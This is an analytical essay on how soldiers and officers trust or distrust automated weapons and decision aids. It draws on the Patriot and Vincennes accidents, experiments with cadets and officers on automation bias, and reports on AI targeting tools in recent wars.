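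When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles that came too fast for people to control each step. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft, but no accident followed, and the Army was very pleased with the system. It then cut the crews' training and staffed them with less experienced people. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of trouble, but he says his arguments for caution had no effect.

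Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a briefing in which the Army admitted that the officers controlling Patriot had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied".

Hawley's main conclusion is that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". An operator in semi-automatic mode still has a button to press. But if he does not know how the computer reaches its classifications, or what its mistakes look like, he has no grounds for refusing and will press the button whenever the computer recommends it, even though a log would record that a person approved every shot.

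Better training may not be enough. Hawley doubts that anyone knows what adequate training for this job would be, because people are very bad at supervising a machine that is nearly always right. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the Army's study of the accidents, described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army later added exercises based on the 2003 accidents and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But in 2010 DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, found that Patriot's complexity had outgrown its operators' abilities and training. In 2017 Hawley wrote that similar incidents still happened in tests, especially when events didn't follow the script.

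Commanders also overcorrected, going in less than two weeks from relying on Patriot too much to hardly relying on it at all. After the second accident the Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units' operations, forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission. Hawley says the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war, and that only luck prevented a disaster, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

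### How many alarms are real

A crew can trust an accurate system too much if real threats are rare. In an invented example, a battery tracks 10 enemy missiles and 990 friendly aircraft. Its computer flags 95 per cent of the missiles and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the aircraft.

| | Objects | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy missiles | 10 | 95% | 9.5 |
| Friendly aircraft | 990 | 5% | 49.5 |
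| Total | 1,000 | | 59 |

The share of alarms that are real is

9.5 ÷ 59 ≈ 16 per cent

Although the computer classifies 95 per cent of all objects correctly, five out of six alarms would be for friendly aircraft. In a training drill with ten missiles and ten aircraft, the same computer would raise ten alarms on average, and 95 per cent of them would be for real missiles. A crew trained in such drills would go to war expecting almost every alarm to be a missile.

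When an alarm has a 16 per cent chance of being real, the rule for Montgomery's captain favours firing only if failing to stop a missile would be more than five times as bad as destroying a friendly aircraft (49.5 ÷ 9.5 ≈ 5.2). That might sometimes be true if the missile would kill a whole crew. But the crew can often improve the odds first by looking at the wider air picture, the kind of check that the crew that shot down the Tornado lacked. Suppose this check clears 90 per cent of the wrongly flagged aircraft, but also wrongly clears 5 per cent of the flagged missiles. About 14 alarms are left, and 65 per cent of them are real.

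The real imbalance was much greater than in the example. Brookings cites figures from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, showing that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the first 30 days of the war, while Iraq made nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to stop. Not every aircraft passed near a battery, so the ratio doesn't give the odds for any one alarm, but it does show why an unanswered IFF challenge was poor evidence. If the transponder had failed on one friendly sortie in 1,000, aircraft on 41 sorties would have been unable to reply, more than four for every missile attack.

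The Americans had sent Patriot to Iraq expecting heavy missile attacks, in which fast automatic fire would have made more sense. The system performed well in the missile attacks that did come. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that Patriots apparently shot down nine Iraqi missiles. Adding the two friendly aircraft makes 11 engagements, which explains the 18 per cent friendly-fire rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. A crew that did not trust the system at all would have spared the aircraft but might have let the missiles through.

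### Seven minutes on the *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, 27 minutes late. Iranian military aircraft used the same airport, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. American intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. One of the ship's guns jammed. To keep the other pointed at the boats, the crew turned the ship so sharply at 30 knots that books and loose equipment fell in the control room.

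About seven minutes passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire. Captain Will Rogers knew of a possible air threat for less than four of those minutes, and for most of that time his attention was on the gunboats. Investigators for the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) had the ship's data tapes, so they could compare the crew's statements with what Aegis had recorded.

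| Time before firing | What crew members reported or later recalled | What Aegis recorded |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 minutes | A military transponder code that Iranian F-14s used | Only a civilian code |
| Under a minute | Repeated calls that the aircraft was losing height | More than 11,000 feet and climbing |
| At launch | About 7,800 feet and 445 knots | 12,950 feet and 385 knots |

The first serious mistake was attributing a military code to the airliner. The sailor responsible for identifying aircraft had selected the airliner on his console as it left Bandar Abbas. But the range setting on a separate IFF device did not follow the selected aircraft, so the device kept sending queries to any aircraft near the airport. Unusual atmospheric conditions let radio signals travel further than normal, and the investigators thought a military aircraft on the ground had probably sent the code. The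 sailor took it for the airliner's and announced an F-14.

Almost everyone in the control room accepted this. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. Rogers had planned to shoot at 20 nautical miles, but he held his fire at that distance because the aircraft was not giving off the radar signals he expected from a fighter. The crew repeatedly warned the aircraft by radio and got no reply, probably because the airliner's pilot was too busy to listen to the emergency channel.

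Then another sailor, whose job was to keep the commanders informed, began calling out that the aircraft was descending. Rogers's senior adviser on air defence passed this on as fact. His console would have shown that the aircraft was climbing, but he didn't check it. He told the investigators that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had worked with and found reliable. Rogers fired at a range of about 10 miles, and the missiles killed all 290 people on the airliner.

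Three other people in the control room supported the report of a descent, but the investigators could not tell whether they had reached that view independently. People who hear the same wrong report can agree with it without checking it. The captain of the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, looked at the same contact and judged it harmless, but he was in a better position to do so, partly because the aircraft was not heading for his ship.

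### Did Aegis identify the airliner?

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that Aegis worked correctly and identified a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off. They present the accident as an example of bias against a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?*, which Kahn later wrote with other colleagues, makes the same claim to support its account of algorithm aversion.

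The official investigation confirms that the aircraft was climbing, but not that Aegis had identified it. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the findings that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types, and that no sensor had clearly indicated that the contact was not an F-14. Aegis did hold the civilian code, but Iranian military aircraft also used civilian codes, so the code alone could not prove that the contact was civilian. After the sailor's announcement, the crew themselves entered "F-14" into the system, and the large screen displayed their mistake from then on.

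Aegis had not made a correct identification for the crew to reject. They first trusted one device too much, taking the IFF reading to be the airliner's, and then ignored good altitude data from another. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone. The altitude error was therefore a case of too little reliance, though it doesn't show that anyone distrusted Aegis.

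There is still disagreement about why several trained people reported a descent. Fogarty's investigators, advised by Navy medical officers, blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously distort the evidence to fit that expectation. They also suggested a simpler explanation, that the sailor may have called out the aircraft's range, which was falling, and his listeners may have mistaken it for altitude.

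Critics of the design blame the way Aegis presented its data. Height appeared only on small read-outs at individual consoles, not on the large screens the commanders were watching. Ding reports that Aegis also did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive heights in their heads or on paper.

Ding also describes a theory from Kristen Dotterway, a naval officer who reconstructed the sequence of events. Aegis first gave the airliner the track number 4474, then automatically changed it to 4131 to match the number the *Sides* was using. The old number went to a distant American aircraft that was coming in to land on a carrier, so anyone who asked about 4474 would have heard about a descending aircraft.

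The investigators denied that such a mix-up had occurred. Yet their timeline shows a *Vincennes* operator selecting track 4474 for five seconds, when it belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away. That aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots that some of the crew remembered for the airliner. The similar speeds suggest a mix-up, but the theory does not explain other errors in the crew's memories. The 7,800 feet, for instance, matched the airliner's height as it fell after the missiles hit.

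The officials and the critics both thought the displays needed improvement. Crowe wanted the large screen to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Defense Secretary, Frank Carlucci, promised to modify the displays and to give Aegis operators psychological tests.

Pressure affected the Patriot and *Vincennes* crews similarly, although the Patriot's computer was wrong and the ship's was mostly right. Both crews acted on the first plausible account of an attack without making the check that might have disproved it. The Patriot crew got that account from the computer, and the sailors got it from a colleague. Pressure may therefore make people check less, so they rely too much on a machine when it raises the alarm and too little on it when a person does.

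Two accidents cannot establish this. Investigators studied these crews because they had fired by mistake, and nobody kept comparable records of crews who waited, checked and were right.

### Software built without its users

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, traces such accidents to decisions made years before the crew used the system. American military software has usually followed the waterfall model, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and soldiers test it near the end. By then a major change costs too much. Ding argues that this causes accidents in three ways: screens confuse their users, nobody learns how soldiers will really operate the system, and the faults soldiers do find go unfixed.

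Ding's evidence on Aegis comes partly from Matt Jaffe, who had served on warships with similar systems in Vietnam and worked in the 1970s for RCA, which built Aegis. Jaffe wanted the system to indicate whether aircraft were climbing or descending, and argued for this until he was "literally screaming" at his boss. He recalled that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in one meeting of a few hours. Government auditors also criticised later tests of Aegis, in which crews could often guess when and from which direction a threat would appear.

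A Patriot failure from the Gulf War is an even clearer case of designers misjudging users. The system's clock lost precision if crews ran it for a long time without restarting it. Engineers knew about the fault and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the system that long. In February 1991, a crew at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, was relying on a system that could no longer track missiles properly. It failed to intercept a Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers.

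Testers knew before 2003 that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or taught operators about it. Patriot's problems with identifying friendly aircraft had also come up in training exercises. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the Defense Science Board said this deficiency was "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had robustly fixed it.

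Ding contrasts this with the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, when the US Air Force helped fly out more than 120,000 people. Planners scheduled arrivals and departures with software from Kessel Run, an Air Force unit that develops programs in short cycles with their users. The sudden increase in flights overloaded the software and caused outages. Within 12 hours the developers had made several repairs, testing changes while liaison officers relayed what users needed.

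The case supports Ding's view that close contact with users makes repairs faster, but it offers less evidence about preventing friendly fire, because planners notice at once when a scheduling program stops loading, while a Patriot crew looking at a false missile sees a system that appears to be working. Ding points out that Kabul was a single operation and that its failures would have had different consequences, such as leaving an aircraft with no tanker to refuel it.

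Ding compares his explanation with two older ones. According to "normal accidents" theory, complex systems with little slack will sometimes fail in ways nobody could foresee. This fits the interference that created the false missile before the F/A-18 accident fairly well, but not the misidentification of the Tornado, which testers had foreseen. Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations", such as the crews who run flight decks on aircraft carriers, instead stress experience, training and a habit of learning from mistakes. Ding accepts that Patriot crews lacked these, but doubts that a better crew would have had enough time and information to overrule the computer.

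That probably understates how much training could have helped the Tornado. A crew who had practised recognising false alarms might have used part of their minute to wait, which the British inquiry thought would probably have saved the aircraft. Of the eight groups of contributing factors the inquiry listed, only the computer's classification criteria are plainly about Patriot's software. The others include rules for firing, missing codes, flight routes and the Tornado's own faulty equipment. Ding fairly replies that military inquiries seldom examine how a system came to be built. He notes that the *Vincennes* report refers to Captain Rogers more than 70 times and never to RCA.

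The explanations are more compatible than the debate over them suggests. Design and testing explain why Patriot produced a foreseeable false alarm, while training and organisation explain why the crew had neither a reason nor the means to question it. Hawley, whom Ding cites to support his theory, gives great weight to both explanations.

Poor design can also make people rely on a machine too little. In another of Ding's cases, the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* hit an oil tanker in 2017 and ten sailors died. Its captain could not understand some of the automatic functions in the ship's new steering system, so he routinely ran it in a backup mode that removed safeguards. Like the gunners who bypassed TACFIRE, he lost protection by avoiding features he disliked.

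### How the Army and the Navy set the controls

Kahn and her co-authors compared Patriot with Aegis because the systems can do similar things, but the Army and Navy have governed them differently.

| Task | Navy crews with Aegis | Army crews with Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a contact | By hand, or by switching on separate rules that send IFF challenges, assign identities and remove false tracks | By hand, or by switching on automatic identification |
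| Firing with a person's approval | The system picks out threats and tells the crew, who engage them | The system picks out and ranks threats, and the crew engage them |
| Firing without it | The system engages targets that meet set conditions unless someone stops it | The same |

The table draws partly on a 1991 Navy training manual and 2002 Army guidance, so its information comes from different years. The Army's guidance made automatic engagement the default, while the Navy preferred people to decide. Several trained sailors work on identifying each contact, and they can do so manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. The manual also warned them that IFF equipment might be faulty.

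Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army built in a bias towards the machine and the Navy a bias towards the human, and that neither prevented disaster. The settings alone explain little, because they report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. We would expect this if, as Hawley concludes, crews were poorly trained.

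The Navy's manual warned crews about faulty IFF, but its procedure was not cautious about firing either. It told crews to send aircraft to look at an unidentified contact. If there was no time for that and no correct reply, they "must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew that doubted its equipment could therefore follow the manual exactly and still shoot down a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

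The Army has since tightened its rules. Brookings reports that its newer manual lets Patriot crews engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which a person decides whether and when to fire. Against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, crews may choose either mode and usually choose automatic. These missiles leave less time to think than aircraft do, so allowing automatic mode against them is sensible as far as speed goes. But in 2003 Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the launcher that killed the F/A-18's pilot was responding to a supposed ballistic missile. Under the newer manual, a crew who believed those classifications could still have left both engagements to the machine.

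## What experiments with soldiers and cadets show

Accident investigators study crews who have fired by mistake. Researchers running an experiment can also count the people who decided correctly, and they can give two groups the same decision while changing only the adviser. They have tested trust in AI this way with American and Australian cadets, Israeli military personnel and senior American officers. Few participants simply obeyed the machine, although many legal scholars and ethicists had feared they would. It is less clear whether soldiers reject good advice, because one of the main figures for how often they do so seems to include people who had already given the right answer.

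### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested 236 West Point cadets, all from an international relations course that every cadet must take. For comparison they used 702 members of the public from nine countries, aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022. The task had four steps:

1. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures without a time limit and got feedback after each.
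2. In each of ten scored rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to call a partly hidden aircraft friendly or enemy.
3. An adviser then gave an opinion. The instructions described it as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. Whatever the description, the advice was right about half the time. In one of the nine conditions no advice came.
4. Participants who had received advice kept their first answer or changed it.

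In the first five rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer against a guide. Some later rounds hid one of the features completely, so Kahn and colleagues counted mistakes only in the easier rounds.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with an AI adviser | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed the answer to match wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
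| Same, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Reported as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent figures understate how often wrong advice misled people, because the adviser was wrong in only about half of those rounds. The adjusted figures count only rounds with wrong advice and allow for differences in practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and knowledge of it. On either measure, wrong advice misled cadets less than half as often as it misled civilians. The experiment tested only errors of commission and had no rounds in which a machine failed to raise a needed alarm.

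Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. They switched almost as often for a human adviser (6.1 per cent) as for an AI (6.5 per cent). Neither description had much effect on the public. The paper's summary table gives overall switching rates about twice as high, at 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, and the paper doesn't explain the difference, so the comparisons are more reliable than the exact rates.

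Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets' trust is well calibrated. But the adviser described as tested was wrong as often as the untested one, so the cadets had matched their trust to what they were told about the machine. Listening more to a tested system is sensible, but it would serve them badly in a unit whose supplier exaggerated its tests.

On a questionnaire about trust in AI, cadets scored almost the same as the public (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the two groups' answers to individual questions differed much more. Cadets were more likely than the public to find AI exciting, but also more likely to think it dangerous. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while the public clearly tended to agree.

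It is unclear why the cadets performed better. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, said in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) that such training could be effective. He added that cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". But the researchers didn't train anyone in the experiment, and participants who knew more about AI were not significantly less likely to follow wrong advice.

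The cadets were also much better at the task. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has little reason to prefer his own answer to an adviser's. The difference between the groups remained after the adjustment for practice scores, but a score from five pictures is only a rough measure of skill. The cadets were also mostly men, from one country, and answered three years later, when AI was more familiar.

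### Did the cadets reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and conclude that people discount good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. They call this algorithm aversion. Judging by the number of rounds, however, they seem to have counted many participants who had no advice to reject.

According to the paper, the analysis covered rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. The expected number of such rounds is easy to work out. Four of the nine conditions had an AI adviser, so the cadets should have had about

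236 cadets × 5 easier rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524 rounds with an AI adviser

Let a be the share of first answers that are right. Correct advice contradicts only wrong first answers, and wrong advice contradicts only right ones. Since half the advice is correct, the share of rounds with a contradiction is

½ × (1 − a) + ½ × a = ½

The AI should therefore have contradicted the cadets in about 262 rounds, regardless of their skill. The paper reports 516, almost exactly the number of all easier rounds with an AI adviser. The public's figures show the same pattern, with 1,560 easier rounds with an AI adviser expected and 1,592 contradictions reported.

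The paper counts someone as following advice only if he changes his answer to match it. A cadet who called an aircraft hostile, got the same answer from the AI and kept his own would appear to have rejected correct advice. The appendix does not show how many participants already agreed with the AI, so nobody can correct the figure exactly from the published data.

We can make a rough estimate if we assume that half the advice was correct and that first answers were right as often as in practice.

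| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with correct advice | 258 | 796 |
| First answer already correct | 199 | 414 |
| First answer wrong, so the advice could help | 59 | 382 |
| Changed to the correct answer | 29 | 78 |
| Kept the wrong answer | 30 (51%) | 304 (80%) |

On this estimate, cadets accepted useful advice much more often than the public did, whereas the paper found no difference between them. The estimate is uncertain, partly because the scored rounds were harder than practice, so more first answers were probably wrong. Chance could also easily have shifted the number of rounds with correct advice by ten or more, which matters when only about 29 cadet answers changed. Even so, the estimate shows that the reported 44.4 per cent can't establish how often cadets resist correct advice from a machine, or that they resist it as much as civilians do.

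This criticism does not undermine the finding on automation bias, since anyone who switches from a right answer to a wrong one has followed bad advice. Excluding the rounds in which participants had already made the same mistake as the AI would widen the gap, to roughly 10 per cent for cadets and 35 per cent for the public.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge a milder problem, that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the AI. Comparing AI with human advisers helps distinguish these explanations. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) used "algorithm aversion" to mean choosing human forecasters over algorithms that forecast better. If cadets had a particular dislike of machines, they should have changed their answers less often on the AI's advice than on the analyst's, but they did not.

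### Shooting at a person with a camera

For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Each trainee played a gunner in a shelter, using a remote weapon to protect a reconnaissance team 500 metres away. They watched 12 filmed scenes of about 20 seconds each and clicked the mouse if they wanted to shoot. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

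Each scene showed an unknown person carrying a gun, a camera or a phone. Some scenes had boxes and labels on the screen, imitating software that recognises objects. The labels were correct in half of these scenes. Neither correct nor incorrect labels significantly changed the share of right decisions.

The researchers had warned participants that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. Dobos and colleagues also suggest that people prefer what they see for themselves, particularly when the choice is serious.

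What these trainees saw for themselves often misled them. In one series, a person came out of a cabin with either a rifle or a camera. The published results for the sharper video give a baseline of 0.84 and an effect of 1.72 for the object in the person's hands. If the researchers used a standard logistic model, the chances of a correct decision, averaged over clothing and labels, were

rifle: 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(0.84 + 1.72)) ≈ 93 per cent

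camera: 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(0.84 − 1.72)) ≈ 29 per cent

The trainees would then have shot the person with the camera about seven times in ten. A correct label made no measurable difference in these scenes, where they badly needed one, but the study was small enough to miss a moderate effect. Within its margin of error, a correct label could have raised the 29 per cent to about 38 or lowered it to about 22.

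The labels were also wrong as often as they were right, so it is hard to call the trainees averse to good advice. Someone who believed every label would have done no better overall. These results show that soldiers can ignore a machine's label even when they can't rely on their own eyes, but not what the same soldiers would do with software that was right 19 times out of 20.

### Approving a strike

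In August 2026, Schneier's *AI for Military Support* drew attention to a much larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution. The study reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, which used a close copy of a real AI targeting system to study decisions about attacks. The experiments produced strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The aversion was weaker when the system explained its recommendations.

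*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, describes what appears to be the same research. He worked on it with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. The gap disappeared when participants had more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

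This design compares a machine with a person, so it avoids the main fault in the West Point figure for aversion. But researchers can't check a strike decision against a correct answer, as they can when someone identifies an aircraft from its silhouette. An officer who hesitates over an AI recommendation that would kill many civilians may be rejecting good advice, or may be right to want more evidence. We could call this hesitation aversion in Dietvorst and colleagues' sense only if we knew that the machine's targets were better than the analyst's.

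More detail made participants as willing to approve a strike recommended by a machine as one recommended by a person, but that does not prove that they made better decisions. An explanation can help someone find a mistake or make it more convincing. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which poorly designed explanations made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. A useful follow-up would give participants detailed explanations for some bad recommendations and count how many they caught.

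The Israeli participants treated a machine's advice differently from a person's, while the West Point cadets did not. One possible reason is that the cadets could check an aircraft against a guide, whereas the Israelis had to accept or reject information they could not check. The prospect of civilian deaths may also have made the Israelis warier of the machine. The groups also differed in nationality and experience, so the comparison cannot confirm either explanation.

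### What senior officers want from a machine

Lushenko used a conjoint experiment to test which features of an AI system raise or lower officers' trust. Each participant at the Army and Naval War Colleges read nine descriptions of an AI system that the US Army was using in a large war. A computer randomly set nine features of each description, including how precise the system was, how much control people kept, how many civilians died and how many soldiers it saved. The officers then rated their trust in the system from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust).

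The computer picked each feature independently, so the very precise systems were on average no more lethal to civilians and no better regulated than the others. Any consistent difference in how officers rated them must therefore come from their precision. Researchers can separate many influences this way with a small group because each officer gives several ratings. In this experiment, about 100 officers produced more than 800.

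Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, on which one step of the original scale is 0.25.

| Change in the description | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | +0.05 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with people | −0.09 |
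| Most civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |

Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect in the table, lowering trust by more than a full step to an average of 0.47, just below neutral. One officer said he would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. It made no clear difference whether the system worked on the ground, in the air or in space, or whether China or an ally also had it.

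The officers trusted systems that shared control with people more than systems that people operated entirely by hand. They also seemed willing to give up some control for greater accuracy. If the effects simply add up, a fully autonomous system with maximum precision would score slightly higher than a shared-control system with moderate precision (0.11 − 0.09 = +0.02). Officers probably wouldn't accept that trade for strikes, because they particularly disliked full autonomy in systems that attack people.

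Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions in the "war room". But the survey's descriptions concerned a technology that the Army was using in a war, and in his summary for the Modern War Institute he describes the same survey as a study of machines on the battlefield. He argues that officers apply similar standards at every level, though he did not ask them about each level separately.

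The descriptions also told officers how many people the system had killed and saved, which a commander cannot know when deciding whether to use it. The large effect of civilian deaths may therefore reflect how officers judge a machine afterwards more than what would make them rely on it beforehand.

The officers gave ratings but did not have to approve or refuse anything, so a low rating was not a refusal. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but accepted that it was a big part of the future. An officer like him could approve a system he distrusts because his superiors want it or the enemy has one. The experiment doesn't show how common that is.

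In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares university students to become officers. The cadets trusted the AI systems more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to work with inaccurate ones, particularly if these contributed a lot to the mission. Since the two groups differ in both age and experience, the surveys can't show whether the cadets will become more demanding as their careers go on.

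### How much carries over to combat

Nobody in these experiments was in danger, and no lives depended on their answers. The West Point cadets earned their bonus points for finishing the survey, whether or not they identified the aircraft correctly. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. Most of the cadets had presumably never been in combat. The senior officers had decades of service, but they were rating descriptions in a classroom.

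Fear could make a soldier accept any warning that might save his platoon, or it could make him stop paying attention to the screen. The *Vincennes* and Patriot accidents suggest that people under pressure check less, whether a person or a machine raises the alarm. Crew members also passed those mistakes to one another, while participants in the aircraft and shooting tests decided alone.

A less obvious difference is that the advisers in the aircraft and shooting tests were wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A soldier who has seen a system get 500 identifications right has far more reason to stop checking than a cadet in a 12-minute survey. These experiments may therefore underestimate the trust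 that Patriot crews developed over years.

Researchers have a practical reason to use bad advisers. If an adviser is right 99 per cent of the time, a participant who completes ten rounds will see 0.1 wrong recommendations on average. With 236 participants, the experiment would produce about 24 errors, too few to compare groups or types of adviser reliably. To study trust in a good machine, researchers must either have participants use it for much longer or plant a few mistakes after a long run of correct answers.

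Differences within an experiment probably carry over to combat better than its percentages do. There is no reason to expect soldiers in combat to follow wrong advice exactly 8 per cent of the time. It is more plausible that information about testing would still affect them, because soldiers and officers asked in other ways also said they wanted it.

### Measuring trust during exercises

The US Army has tried to bring research closer to combat conditions by studying soldiers while they use armed machines. For *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected data from 114 soldiers, most of them infantry, at six events. These ranged from a tabletop war game to live firing with bomb-dropping drones and a four-legged robot that carried a gun. The researchers fixed cameras and microphones to soldiers' uniforms and spent a month with units during mock battles.

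In a questionnaire, Mezzacappa and colleagues asked soldiers to compare the machine with a "battle buddy" at jobs such as giving covering fire and avoiding friendly fire. To see what the questionnaire measured, they used factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people tend to answer alike. One group was about following the mission plan, another was about danger and negligence, and a third compared the machine with a soldier. In a fourth group, positive questions about trust counted against the factor they were supposed to measure. The researchers concluded that the questionnaire might not be a clear measure of trust, partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

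The trust scores have not yet been published. One part of the work could be particularly valuable because it followed the same soldiers as they gained experience. Eleven members of a platoon answered the questions before training on an armed drone, after training, and after missions with their platoon and their company.

During the live firing, three groups used the drones with varying success until all three drones had broken, which ended the event. The four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six operators managed to adjust its sights and finish a round of practice. These failures gave soldiers plenty of reason to distrust both machines, and they could have done so without having any opinion about AI.

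*Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a separate survey that asked more than 130 soldiers what they wanted from autonomous weapons. Some would never use one, while others would let it find, choose and attack targets. They generally welcomed the development of these weapons but saw them as tools rather than teammates. They worried about accuracy, batteries, weight, weather and lost connections. Some thought they would have to stay near the machine and watch it closely, which would reduce the safety and spare time it was meant to give them.

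When soldiers described in their own words how accurate the AI needed to be, they wanted at least 90 per cent accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted 100 per cent for friendly troops and civilians. But when a questionnaire asked how confident the AI would have to be before they acted, the average answer was 70 to 80 per cent.

Under the rule for firing at an unidentified object, acting at 75 per cent certainty makes sense if a mistaken shot is three times as bad as a missed enemy (75 ÷ 25). A soldier who insisted on 100 per cent certainty could never fire. The answers may conflict less than they seem, because the questionnaire covered several stages of an attack and some of its targets were vehicles or robots. Only 22 people answered this questionnaire and ten answered a related one, so the averages are little more than a guide for further research.

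The soldiers' requests for information are more useful. They wanted to know how a weapon tells friend from foe and how often it had succeeded and failed on similar missions. They also wanted to try it themselves in bad conditions, or hear from soldiers who had, and to see tests by people with no stake in the result.

Finnish officers gave similar answers. *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, by Turunen and Keinonen, reports a survey of 134 officers on a staff course in 2023 and 2025. Many said they would rely on an AI system's picture of the battlefield only after enough testing, and only if they understood how the system worked. By autumn 2025, most of those surveyed wanted the armed forces to use AI as widely as possible, because they thought restrictions would only help the enemy.

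## How troops treat AI target recommendations in current wars

In Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, armies have used software that proposes targets, or ways to hit them, much faster than people could. Ukrainian soldiers generally still pick the target themselves. Israeli officers who spoke to reporters about Gaza disagree with their military about whether anyone properly checked the software's suggestions. American figures from the war with Iran show how fast the staff worked, but not how often they rejected a suggestion.

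The people who see the software's output range from a drone pilot near the front to a general in a headquarters.

| System | What it offers | Who acts on it | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIS Arta (Ukraine) | Guns within range of a target | Artillery units and their commanders | 30–45 seconds from target to fire mission, at best |
| Delta (Ukraine) | A shared map of enemy positions | Troops and commanders at every level | 3–5 minutes from report to first shell, in one battalion |
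| Self-steering drones (Ukraine) | A lock on the target | The drone's pilot | The last 500 metres of flight, in one model |
| Lavender (Israel) | Names of suspected fighters | Intelligence officers | About 20 seconds per name, disputed |
| Maven (United States) | Possible targets found in sensor data | Headquarters staff and senior commanders | Minutes instead of hours or days |

### Linking observers to guns in Ukraine

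Ukrainian volunteers built Kropyva ("nettle") in 2014 to calculate artillery fire and help soldiers plan and navigate. Units also use it to share enemy positions and pass on orders. Wealthy donors paid for it, according to UNITED24 Media, a government-backed outlet.

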